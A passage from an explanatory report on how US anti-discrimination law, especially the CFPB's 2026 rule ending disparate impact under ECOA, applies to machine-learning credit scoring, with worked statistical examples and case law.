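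The CFPB expects its rule to save lenders money on testing models for disparities, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives. It also expects lenders to experiment with new modelling techniques and data sources. It accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but did not estimate these effects because it lacked the data. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on major rules, records that the CFPB could not quantify the effects on lenders for the same reason. The CFPB expects the effects on both groups to be limited because the FHA and some state laws still apply.

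Another federal enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave up disparate impact claims soon after the rule took effect. In 1994, it had joined the Department of Justice and other agencies in a policy statement that recognised such claims under ECOA. In a new statement, which Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates to 7 August 2026, the FTC concluded that it had exceeded its powers by bringing these claims and said it would no longer pursue them "in any context". It will still bring disparate treatment cases. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the FTC also dropped compliance obligations for three companies that had settled with it under President Biden.

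### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders measure and reduce disparities. The companies say they have already lost work because lenders expect to need less of this help.

National Fair Housing Alliance argues that the rule contradicts ECOA and also challenges how the CFPB made it. The complaint alleges that the CFPB found no concrete problem with the old regulation, ignored important comments, and failed to consult small businesses as the law requires. It also alleges that Russell Vought, who signed the rule as acting director, held that post unlawfully.

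If the court strikes down the rule because of Vought's appointment or a procedural defect, the old text returns, but the court need not decide whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB could then correct the defect and reissue the rule. Only a ruling on ECOA itself would help settle the question for private plaintiffs.

No such ruling is likely before 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old rule in force during the case. Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027. The losing side will probably appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which remarked in 2006 that ECOA lacks language about effects, a remark that won't help the plaintiffs.

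The second suit began on 29 October 2026 in the federal district court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the plaintiffs are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. They challenge the end of the effects test, the CFPB's narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and its new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups. National Fair Housing Alliance challenges the same three changes. An appeal in the Massachusetts case would go to a different appeals court, so the two suits could produce conflicting decisions, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

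Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says only that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well rule that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims.

### A loan refused in August 2026

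Suppose the invented lender refused a car loan to a woman in group B in August 2026, a few weeks after the rule took effect. She suspects that the score has an unjustified disparate impact, but has no evidence that the lender intended one.

The rule does not prevent her from suing. Courts once had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written for consumer lawyers, explains that a court would now have to reject the CFPB's interpretation to allow a disparate impact claim under ECOA.

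*Loper Bright* also makes the old Regulation B less useful to her, since a court need not accept the Federal Reserve's interpretation either. She can still argue, as some commenters did, that an interpretation adopted soon after Congress passed the law deserves great weight. That would favor the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading over one the CFPB adopted almost fifty years later. Her chances at trial also depend on where she sues. A district court in California would have *Miller* as a precedent, although the lender would argue that later Supreme Court decisions have undermined it.

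Even if she wins this argument, she may not receive damages. ECOA provides a defense, at 15 U.S.C. 1691e(e), for a lender that acted in good faith and in conformity with an official CFPB rule or interpretation. The defense applies even if a court later finds the rule invalid. In August 2026, the official text said the effects test did not apply, so the lender can argue that it did what the regulation allowed.

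She could reply that the regulation permitted the score but did not require it, and that a lender which had used the same score for years was not relying on the new rule at all. A court might give this argument some weight, especially if the lender cannot show that anyone there considered the rule. But a defense limited to conduct that a rule requires would be of little use to lenders, who mostly consult regulations to learn what they may do. The lender's position looks stronger, unless she finds evidence that it used the score to exclude group B. The new rule would not protect that use, because intentional proxies are still unlawful under it.

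The date of the refusal therefore matters a great deal. The table assumes that the courts eventually hold that ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

| Date of refusal | Regulation B on that date | Likely position of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Recognises the effects test | Cannot use the new rule as a defense |
| August 2026 | Rejects the effects test | Probably has a good-faith defense |
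| After a court strikes down the rule nationwide | Recognises the effects test again | Cannot use the rule as a defense for new refusals |

Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone refused in June 2026 can wait for the courts to rule on the regulation and still bring a claim. The August applicant has the same five years but much less to gain. The defense covers only what the lender did while the rule was in force, so she might still obtain an order against future use of the score. Because the Washington plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction, the number of refused applicants in her position will keep growing until the case ends.

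The defense applies only to liability under ECOA. If her state's credit discrimination law allows disparate impact claims, she can sue under that law instead. If she had been refused a home loan, she could have sued under the FHA.

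## Step one: proving that the model causes a disparity

A refused applicant has to identify a specific practice before she can prove that it causes a disparity, whichever law she sues under. In *Griggs*, the practice was easy to identify, because a diploma requirement is a single rule and anyone can count the people it excludes. The practice is harder to identify when a lender uses a score learned from thousands of features.

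### Which part of the system is the practice

Plaintiffs suing the hypothetical lender could challenge a single feature, the whole model, the data behind it or the approval threshold. Each challenge requires different evidence.

A single feature excludes nobody on its own, although it is the part of the model that looks most like a diploma requirement. In the invented town, deleting either place or pay from the data would leave the model predicting a 6% default rate for every applicant, so the lender would approve everyone and the disparity would disappear. Each feature therefore causes the whole disparity, in the sense that there would be none without it, even though neither is correlated with sex.

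Overlapping features create the opposite problem. If a lender records both utilization and total card debt, a model retrained without one can recover most of the lost information from the other. Removing either one alone then barely changes the disparity, and the lender can truthfully say that neither causes it. Plaintiffs who test the features one at a time might lose even though the features together produce a large disparity.

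Challenging the whole model is simpler, because the plaintiffs need only compare approval rates among the people it scored. Employment law has supported this approach since 1991, when Title VII began letting workers treat a decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". That phrase fairly describes a boosted-tree model, in which one branch may depend on several features. But the provision covers only employment, so a lender could argue that credit plaintiffs must identify a more specific practice.

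Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, note that a plaintiff could also challenge the training data or the outcome that the model predicts. For example, the lender may have made few loans to group B and so judge its members poorly. To prove that this causes the disparity, the plaintiff would have to train a second model on better data and show that the gap narrows. That would require repayment records for people like those the lender turned away, which may not exist.

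The threshold is much easier to test, since anyone with the recorded scores can recalculate who would pass at a different threshold. But plaintiffs who challenge only the threshold don't contest how the model ranks applicants. If group B's scores are generally lower, most thresholds will produce some disparity, and the parties will then be arguing about how much risk the lender should accept.

Two recent mortgage cases show why this choice matters. Nine applicants sued Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, alleging that it ran every application through one secret underwriting algorithm. The trial judge let their disparate impact claims proceed in 2024 but, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), warned that the claims might fail later if the applicants could not link the underwriting process to the disparities.

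In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit partly revived the plaintiffs' attempt to sue on behalf of all minority applicants. Navy Federal Credit Union (2026) attached the ruling to a request for more time to seek Supreme Court review. The majority relied on the allegation that Navy Federal used a single algorithm for everyone. If that is true, one trial could settle whether the algorithm, "as opposed to some other variable(s)", produces the disparity.

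The plaintiffs suing Wells Fargo had to support a similar theory with evidence. They challenged what they called the "CORE/ECS underwriting system", but the *Order re Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes several separate tools. CORE guided staff through an application and made no lending decisions. A "Risk Engine" sorted applicants into risk classes using tens of thousands of business rules. ECS consisted of two scorecards, each simple enough to calculate by hand. Human underwriters made the final decision.

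The judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action. National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case* reports that he found no demonstrated connection between ECS and the gap in approval rates. ABA Banking Journal's *Class certification denied in mortgage discrimination lawsuit against Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs failed to show either "robust causality" or issues common to the whole class. A lender whose model makes every decision may therefore be easier to sue than one whose staff can overrule it, because there are fewer other possible causes of a disparity.

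### What "robust causality" requires

The phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which accepted disparate impact claims under the FHA. A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas officials of concentrating subsidized housing in Black neighborhoods. The officials had approved tax credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas that were less than 10% white, but only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The trial judge thought this was enough for a prima facie case, meaning one that the defendant has to answer.

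The Supreme Court sent the case back and warned that a disparity is not enough unless the plaintiff can identify a policy that causes it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, feared that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. He cautioned that a single decision about where to build may not be a policy at all, and that officials have not caused a disparity if federal law left them little choice. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas reconsidered the evidence and found that the nonprofit had not proved a prima facie case.

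Kennedy also wrote that the requirement protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". A lender could rely on those words, since it did not create the differences in income, wealth and credit history that its scores reflect. But Duke Power had not created the difference in high school graduation rates either. Its diploma requirement turned an existing difference in schooling into a difference in jobs, much as a credit score turns a difference in credit records into a difference in loans. Kennedy relied on *Griggs* throughout, so he can hardly have meant to rule out such claims. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, nonetheless complains that courts applying the requirement have used an analysis "devoid of history".

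Appeals courts disagree about how demanding step one is. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) called the plaintiff's burden "modest" when it upheld a verdict against Emigrant, a New York lender. Emigrant had marketed mortgages with an 18% default interest rate to Black and Hispanic homeowners. Emigrant Mortgage Company (2025) asked the Supreme Court to clarify the causation requirement, arguing that five other appeals courts had split over its meaning. The Court declined to hear the case on 12 January 2026, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports.

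The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is stricter, so evidence that might succeed in New York could fail there. According to Loyola University New Orleans' *Discriminatory Effect*, plaintiffs in the circuit must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority group "the dominant group" among those affected. Group B makes up 1,160 (27%) of the 4,360 people the invented lender refused, so it is not dominant, and the plaintiffs would fail the second test even though the lender refused 58% of group B and only 40% of group A. They might pass the first test if the gap widened when the lender replaced an older scorecard, and if the court counted a new model as a change in enforcement.

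### Measuring the disparity

The invented lender approves 42% of applicants in group B and 60% in group A. The ratio of these rates is its AIR of 0.70, and the difference is 18 percentage points. Group B's refusal rate is 1.45 times group A's (58% against 40%).

A gap can arise by chance, especially in a small sample. A common test divides the difference in approval rates by its standard error, the typical size of the differences that chance would produce if both groups really had the same approval rate:

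z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two approval rates, p is the overall rate (0.564), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants (8,000 and 2,000). The standard error is about 0.0124, so z is 0.18 / 0.0124, or about 14.5. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspect. With a z of 14.5, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap in approval rates.

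A statistically significant gap can still be small. With a million applicants divided between the groups in the same proportion, approval rates of 60% and 59.7% would give a z of about 2.4 but an AIR of 0.995. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic UDAP* that regulators' guidance and enforcement practice point to a second requirement, practical significance: the gap must be big enough to matter. Courts have been divided on whether plaintiffs must prove practical significance at step one.

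The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares the scores themselves, before the lender applies a threshold:

SMD = (average score of A − average score of B) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the averages are 600 for group A and 555 for group B. The SMD is then (600 − 555) / 100 = 0.45. A threshold of 575 gives approval rates of 60% for group A and 42% for group B, as in the example.

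### The four-fifths rule

An AIR of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical test in discrimination law. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which they generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule gave the agencies a convenient way to decide which employers to examine. It is not conclusive even in employment. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people.

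The four-fifths rule has never been part of ECOA, the FHA or Regulation B. Gillis and colleagues add that neither HUD's 2013 housing rule nor the federal agencies' joint policy statement on lending sets a numerical threshold. Some commentators have suggested that a gap in loan approvals becomes practically significant when the AIR falls below 0.90, and lenders choose their own cut-offs for internal testing. An AIR of 0.85 would pass the four-fifths rule but fail the 0.90 threshold, and neither result would settle the legal question.

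### How the lender's choices move the numbers

A fixed cut-off is also awkward because the AIR depends on how selective the lender is. The table uses the bell curves above and changes only the threshold. It rounds approval rates to the nearest whole percentage and calculates the other figures from those.

| Threshold | A approved | B approved | AIR | Gap | B's refusal rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
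| 500 | 84% | 71% | 0.85 | 13 points | 1.81 |
| 575 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 18 points | 1.45 |
| 650 | 31% | 17% | 0.55 | 14 points | 1.20 |

The model ranks every applicant in the same order in all three rows, and the SMD stays at 0.45. Yet the lender passes the four-fifths rule at a threshold of 500 and fails it badly at 650. The ratio of refusal rates has the opposite pattern, making the strictest threshold look the fairest. A plaintiff will quote whichever figure looks worse, so a court should at least see both approval rates. The SMD doesn't depend on the threshold, but it counts differences among people far above or below it, whose scores don't affect whether they get a loan.

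The AIR also depends on who applies. Suppose that an online tool had told 500 of the refused members of group B not to bother applying. The lender would then have approved 840 of 1,500 applicants from group B, or 56%, and its AIR would have risen from 0.70 to 0.93 without any additional loans. Discouraged applicants do not appear in the approval data, so plaintiffs who suspect this would have to challenge the tool as a separate practice.

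Laufer and colleagues make the related point that a model's disparity depends on the people it scores. A lender tests a new model on past applicants, who may differ from those who apply after its launch. Plaintiffs can use data on the actual applicants, and they do not have to wait to see who repays, because measuring an approval gap requires only the decisions and each applicant's group.

A lender also controls outcomes other than approval. Suppose the invented lender charges all its current borrowers 14% interest, then approves another 360 members of group B at 24%. Both groups now have a 60% approval rate and the AIR is 1.00, but group B's average interest rate is 17%, three points above group A's. The lender could also create a disparity by approving everyone but offering group B smaller loans. The Navy Federal plaintiffs sought to represent people who were refused, people who paid more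 and people whose applications took longer. Each of these outcomes needs its own comparison, and a price comparison leaves out everyone the lender refused.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All these calculations require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. For most loans other than mortgages, neither the lender nor the plaintiff knows applicants' race, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The ban was meant to keep this information from loan officers, but it also makes discrimination harder to measure. A lender may collect this information for a voluntary self-test that meets the regulation's conditions, though this does not help an outsider.

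Mortgages are different because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race. CNN used these reports to show that in 2022 Navy Federal approved more than 75% of white applicants for new conventional mortgages but less than 50% of Black applicants, which implies an AIR below 0.67. The public records leave out credit scores, so someone studying mortgages knows little about applicants' risk. A credit card company knows much more about risk but has to guess applicants' race.

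The usual way to guess is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Black and colleagues report that a CFPB paper on the method gave many lenders the confidence to test for discrimination without collecting the data directly. BISG works as follows:

1. Look up the applicant's surname in Census tables to find the share of people with that name in each racial or ethnic group. Suppose that 30% are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups.
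2. Find the small Census area that contains the applicant's address, and look up what share of each group's national population lives there. Suppose that it is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 2 in every 100,000 people from other groups.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each group: 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.10 × 2 = 0.2.
4. Divide each result by their total, 2.0. The applicant has an estimated 60% probability of being Black, 30% of being white and 10% of belonging to another group.

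In symbols, where r is the group, s the surname and g the area:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The calculation assumes that within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is not quite true, since relatives often live near each other. Census tables also describe residents rather than loan applicants. If the Black residents of an area are less likely than their white neighbors to apply to a particular lender, BISG will overestimate how many of its applicants from that area are Black.

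An analyst can use the probabilities as weights, counting the applicant above as 0.6 of a Black applicant, 0.3 of a white applicant and 0.1 of an applicant from another group. The analyst can instead assign each person to their most likely group. Either approach can distort the AIR, even when the probabilities are right on average.

Suppose BISG gives 2,000 of the invented lender's applicants a 60% probability of belonging to group B, and the other 8,000 a 10% probability. These probabilities are accurate, so the first set contains 1,200 members of group B and the second contains 800. The table shows what an analyst would find under two explanations of the disparity.

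| How approvals differ | True AIR | AIR using weights | AIR using most likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sets, the lender approves 60% of A and 42% of B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| The lender approves 40% of the first set and 60% of the second, whatever their group | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the true gap in approval rates is 18 points. Using weights gives an estimate of 4.5 points, and assigning people to their most likely group gives 9. Both estimates are too low because BISG cannot tell members of group B from members of group A who have similar names and addresses, so it mixes their different approval rates. In the second row, the two groups have equal approval rates within each set, and using weights gives the correct answer. Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerates the disparity, because it counts everyone in the set with the lower approval rate as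 group B and everyone in the other set as group A.

An analyst who has only BISG probabilities cannot tell which row is closer to the truth. A lender that reports an AIR of 0.92 might have a true AIR of 0.70. In their audit of the online lending platform, Coots and colleagues used BISG probabilities as weights, then repeated the analysis by assigning each person to the most likely racial group. The results were qualitatively similar, which suggests that the choice between these methods mattered little, but both methods could share an error. They inferred sex from first names.

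### Whether the plaintiff must account for risk

Even a correctly measured AIR of 0.70 does not show that the lender misjudged anyone, because a lower approval rate may reflect lower creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues point out. Economists at the federal regulator of credit unions found that minority mortgage applicants were 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely as white ones to be refused. They warned that this "should not be interpreted as evidence of discrimination", because their data lacked important risk factors. Navy Federal Credit Union similarly argued in court that objective credit criteria explained its refusals.

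The plaintiffs' best reply is that this is a matter for step two, where the lender has to justify its practice. The order matters in practice because removing the effect of risk at step one would mean comparing applicants who are alike on every feature the model uses. An automated model gives such applicants the same decision whatever their race, so the disparity would disappear. If courts required this comparison at step one, almost no automated score could fail. Coots and colleagues note that an audit of this kind would "correctly" find no effect of race. The lender in the invented town would pass too, because women and men with the same place and pay get the same answer.

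Controlling for risk can work against plaintiffs who blame a score, as the Wells Fargo case shows. Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, found that a gap in approval rates remained after controlling for key underwriting factors. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation but replied that only a review of individual files could show why the bank had refused people. The remaining gap is also poor evidence against the scorecard, though it is useful evidence of unfair discretion. A scorecard gives the same score to people with the same inputs, so a gap that remains among them points to the bank's other rules, its human underwriters or facts missing from the analysis.

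A court might still ask plaintiffs to compare only qualified applicants, as *Wards Cove* did for jobs. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs tried something similar by limiting most of their proposed classes to people whom an automated system or the bank's own score had approved. This limit makes sense when plaintiffs challenge what happened after scoring, but if they challenge the score itself, it assumes that the score correctly identifies qualified applicants, which the lender has yet to prove.

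## Step two: whether prediction of default justifies the model

A lender would normally defend its score by using its own records to show that people with low scores default more often than people with high scores. Courts have accepted this kind of justification in principle, but they have given little guidance on how accurate the predictions must be or whether every feature in a model has to improve them.

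### What courts have accepted

In 1995, a car repair shop in Chicago applied to South Shore Bank for a $230,000 business loan. The federal Small Business Administration, whose guarantee the bank would have sought, required applicants to describe their criminal history. The shop's Black president, Jerry Bonner, listed five arrests that had not led to convictions and one conviction for aggravated battery. The bank turned the shop down, partly because of this record. Bonner and the shop sued under ECOA, arguing that the bank's use of criminal records had a disparate impact on Black men.

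In *A.B. & S. Auto Service, Inc. v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), the federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the bank. Judge Ann Claire Williams wrote that a lender must show a "manifest relationship" between the challenged practice and the applicant's creditworthiness, meaning that the practice must make the lender's evaluation system "more predictive than it would be otherwise".

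The bank met this standard without any statistics. Williams accepted that SBA rules required the bank to consider an applicant's character, and that Bonner had admitted to bad judgment in several of the incidents. She cited no evidence that borrowers with criminal records repay less often. This part of her ruling did not decide the case, because Bonner had already failed at step one by relying on arrest rates in the general population. A lender with a tested default model could offer much better evidence than South Shore Bank, though a stricter judge might ask whether each part of the model makes it "more predictive".

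In *Lewis v. ACB Business Services* (1998), the Sixth Circuit wrote that Congress had intended ECOA to prohibit only credit decisions based on "characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness". Coots and colleagues, who quote this sentence, conclude that creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying a disparity in lending. This is narrower than the "legitimate business need" in the old Regulation B commentary, so a lender defending a disparity by pointing to cheaper processing or higher revenue could cite that commentary but little case law.

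Countrywide, then one of the largest US mortgage lenders, tried a different defense. It calculated a "par rate" for each borrower from objective measures of risk, but let loan officers and brokers add charges at their discretion. Black borrowers alleged that they were more than three times as likely as white borrowers to receive a high-cost home loan. Countrywide replied that it was selling loans for what people would pay after negotiating in a market. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank, N.A.* (2008), Judge Nancy Gertner of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected this argument, writing that the discrimination statutes were necessary because "the market could not self-correct for discrimination".

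Gertner was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume the allegations were true. Countrywide had cited market forces to argue that it had no specific pricing policy, which is a step one question, and nobody had yet tried to prove a justification. Her opinion is therefore a strong hint about step two rather than a ruling on it. She and Williams also seem to have differed on the burden of proof. Williams put the "onus" on the lender, while Gertner wrote in a footnote that *Wards Cove* still applied outside Title VII.

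These cases matter for machine learning because a model can predict many things besides repayment. A lender could train one to find applicants who will accept a high interest rate without shopping around. The model might be very accurate, but Coots and colleagues think a disparity resulting from such pricing would probably be unlawful, because willingness to pay is not creditworthiness.

### The federal definition of a sound scoring system

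Regulation B has a standard of its own for scoring systems. Section 1002.2(p), as the CFPB sets it out, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system by four conditions:

1. Its data come from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developer built it to evaluate creditworthiness in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, such as minimizing bad debts and operating expenses.
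3. Its developer used accepted statistical principles to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

A lender may buy a credit scoring system from someone else, but must validate the system on its own loans once it has enough of them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests checking an existing system by calculating the delinquency rate in each range of scores, or by testing whether recent applicants still resemble the people in the validation sample.

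A boosted-tree model can meet all four conditions, but that does not settle step two, because the purpose of the definition is to determine which systems may use age as a predictor. Systems that do not meet it count as "judgmental" and may use age only in limited ways. When the CFPB deleted the 1995 warning about neutral factors, it was abolishing the effects test under ECOA altogether, not deciding that sound systems pass.

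The conditions also leave out much of what a court would want to know. They set no minimum accuracy, so a system with an AUC of 0.55 might qualify, and they do not require the lender to check whether the score works equally well for each protected group.

Still, Skanderson and Ritter (2014) reason in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* that a lender can more easily demonstrate a business justification for a system that meets the definition, because the system was developed rigorously. They add that a lender can lose this advantage by changing the weights by hand, letting staff overrule the score too often, or applying a model built on borrowers with strong credit to people with weak credit. In a 2012 settlement, the CFPB alleged that American Express had violated ECOA with a system that scored younger and older applicants separately. The problem was how the company introduced the system,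 not how well it predicted default. For eight months, American Express had used the new system only for applicants aged 35 and under.

### Justifying the model or each feature

Williams asked whether a "practice" makes a credit evaluation more predictive. If the practice is the whole model, the lender only has to show that the score predicts better than no score, which almost any working model does. If the practice is a single feature, the natural test is to retrain the model without it and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

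In the invented town, a model that uses both place and pay has an AUC of about 0.59. Removing either one lowers it to 0.5, which is chance, so both features pass. But overlapping features, such as utilization and total card debt, would both fail, because removing either one reduces accuracy by almost nothing. A court that applied this test strictly to each feature in turn could find both unjustified, even though the lender needs at least one of them.

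A feature can also improve predictions for a reason the law does not accept. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank whose model uses changes of last name and the number of joint bank accounts to predict default, and these two features together explain all the differences in default risk. A statistician then adds marital status, which ECOA protects, and finds that the other two features no longer explain anything. They had predicted default only because they revealed who was divorced. If prediction alone were enough at step two, the bank could justify using these features even though the law bars it from using marital status itself.

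Real features are rarely perfect substitutes for race. Skanderson and Ritter discuss location, which may predict default because local economies differ, but which also follows racial patterns of residence. They recommend measuring the economic conditions directly where possible, since these may predict default better than location does. A lender that cannot identify those conditions has to consider whether location improves accuracy enough to justify the legal risk.

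### The input accountability test

In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a statistical test for each input, based on Title VII's three steps. They worry that a model may penalize qualified members of a protected group. Height requirements for prison guards illustrate the problem. In 1977, the Supreme Court struck down Alabama's minimum height and weight, which the state had defended as a way to hire strong guards. Taller people may be stronger on average, but a woman is usually shorter than a man of the same strength, so a height requirement excludes women who are strong enough for the job.

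For a credit model, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a legitimate target, such as repayment.
2. Use past records to fit the equation: input = a + b × target + residual. The residual is the part of the input that the target does not explain.
3. Check whether the residual is correlated with the protected characteristic.
4. If it is, exclude the input, because it treats equally qualified people differently according to their group. If it is not, the lender may use it.

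Suppose a lender wants to use the age of the phone someone applies on. The lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 950 | 950 |
| Repaid and had an old phone | 190 (20%) | 380 (40%) |
| Defaulted | 50 | 50 |
| Defaulted and had an old phone | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |

Having an old phone predicts default. Of the 620 borrowers with old phones, 8.1% defaulted, compared with 3.6% of the rest. On these figures, including phone age could well make the lender's system more predictive, as Williams required.

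But it fails the input accountability test. Among borrowers who repaid, 40% of group B and 20% of group A had old phones, compared with 30% overall. Among those who defaulted, the rates were 60% and 40%, compared with 50% overall. The residual is therefore correlated with group membership. A lender that refused everyone with an old phone would turn away reliable borrowers in group B at twice the rate of those in group A.

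A lender can run the test before launching a model, and a regulator or court can repeat it afterwards. Using it may not reduce accuracy much. In a presentation on a credit application, Bartlett and colleagues report that a measure of the model's fit fell from 0.108 to 0.1054, apparently because they had removed inputs that failed, and describe the results as "workable to firms".

### The input fallacy

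In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that examining inputs cannot work for models of this kind. She simulated algorithmic pricing with mortgage data and found that excluding protected characteristics did not address concerns about discrimination. Large datasets contain so many correlations, and machine learning is so flexible, that excluding race from a model's inputs does not rule out the model's use of race.

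Removing an input may achieve little if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose the lender drops phone age but keeps the browser version, screen size and other technical details, which together predict whether a phone is old with 95% accuracy. A retrained model can flag 41% of group B's reliable borrowers and 23% of group A's, instead of 40% and 20%. The lender could test and remove the technical details too, but the same information may be spread thinly across hundreds of other features. With a million past loans, even a difference of half a percentage point between the groups would be statistically significant. A strict version of the test might therefore reject nearly every input, while a lenient one might allow many small differences that add up.

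A model can also fail even when each of its inputs passes the input accountability test. In the invented town, half of the women who would repay work in the north, as do half of the men who would repay. The same is true of weekly pay, so both inputs pass the test. But the model that combines them approves only about 19 of the 185 women who would repay, compared with 173 of the 191 men.

If the test were applied to the finished score instead, the score would clearly fail in the town, even though its estimates are correct for everyone there, because women and men with the same employer default equally often. The lender can see where people work but not which of them will repay. Bartlett and colleagues would say that the women who would have repaid were qualified. A lender would say that applicants are qualified if their known circumstances suggest a low risk, and that most of these women were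 not qualified in that sense when they applied.

This disagreement about what "qualified" means is harder to resolve than the choice between testing inputs and testing models. The credit cases fit the lender's definition better, since Williams asked only about prediction. Bartlett and colleagues think that focusing only on predictive accuracy contradicts long-standing discrimination law. They also suspect that policies aimed at a model's outputs lead to corrections that courts will not allow. Gillis wants regulators to examine outcomes anyway, because she thinks the alternative gives false comfort.

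A lender could reasonably justify each characteristic in a scorecard that has only a dozen. A judge will probably have to ask whether a model with thousands of features is justified as a whole, and use tests of individual features mainly to find the ones that need an explanation. A good AUC will not be enough to justify the model, because a model can rank past borrowers well and still be a poor basis for refusing people.

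### A badly chosen target

A model's accuracy is relevant only if the model predicts something the lender may legitimately care about. Gillis notes that bias can enter when a model predicts a biased human decision or when the lender measures the outcome imperfectly. A lender that trained a model to reproduce its loan officers' past approvals might get an excellent AUC without learning anything about repayment.

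The problem is less obvious when the model's target is close to default. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 borrowers in each group default, but 80 in group B and 55 in group A are 30 days late at some point. Some people in group B have irregular wages and catch up later. A perfectly accurate model of late payment would rate group B as 45% riskier on average, although both groups default at the same rate. The lender could reply that chasing late payments costs money, and section 1002.2(p) mentions operating expenses. A court would need to know how much late payment costs the lender, since the cost of a few reminder letters would hardly justify refusing someone a loan.

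Even default is only a rough measure of what a lender loses. The online platform that Coots and colleagues audited set its prices using the "cumulative loss rate", the share of the loan that it expects never to collect:

loss rate = (1/P₀) × the sum over all periods of f(t) × (P_t − R_t)

P₀ is the amount of the loan, f(t) is the probability of default in period t, P_t is what the borrower still owes then, and R_t is what the lender expects to recover. Suppose a borrower of $10,000 has a 6% chance of defaulting when $8,000 is outstanding and a 4% chance of defaulting when $3,000 is outstanding, and the lender expects to recover nothing. The loss rate is (0.06 × 8,000 + 0.04 × 3,000) / 10,000, or 6%. Another borrower with the same loan and the same 10% chance of default, but only when $3,000 is outstanding, would have a loss rate of 3%. A model that predicted only the probability of default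 would rate the two as equally risky.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

A lender can check its predictions only for people who received a loan, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The hypothetical lender refused a larger share of group B, so it knows least about that group. Its AUC covers only the applicants it accepted, although the plaintiffs are complaining about its rejections. Section 1002.2(p) calls for data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, a condition that a lender can meet only approximately if it has studied only its own borrowers.

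A lender's old rule can affect its later models. If the lender used to refuse everyone with less than two years of credit history, it has no evidence about how such people repay. A new model will still score them, but only by extrapolating from people with longer histories. If the score underestimates how likely they are to repay, the lender refuses them again and never discovers the mistake.

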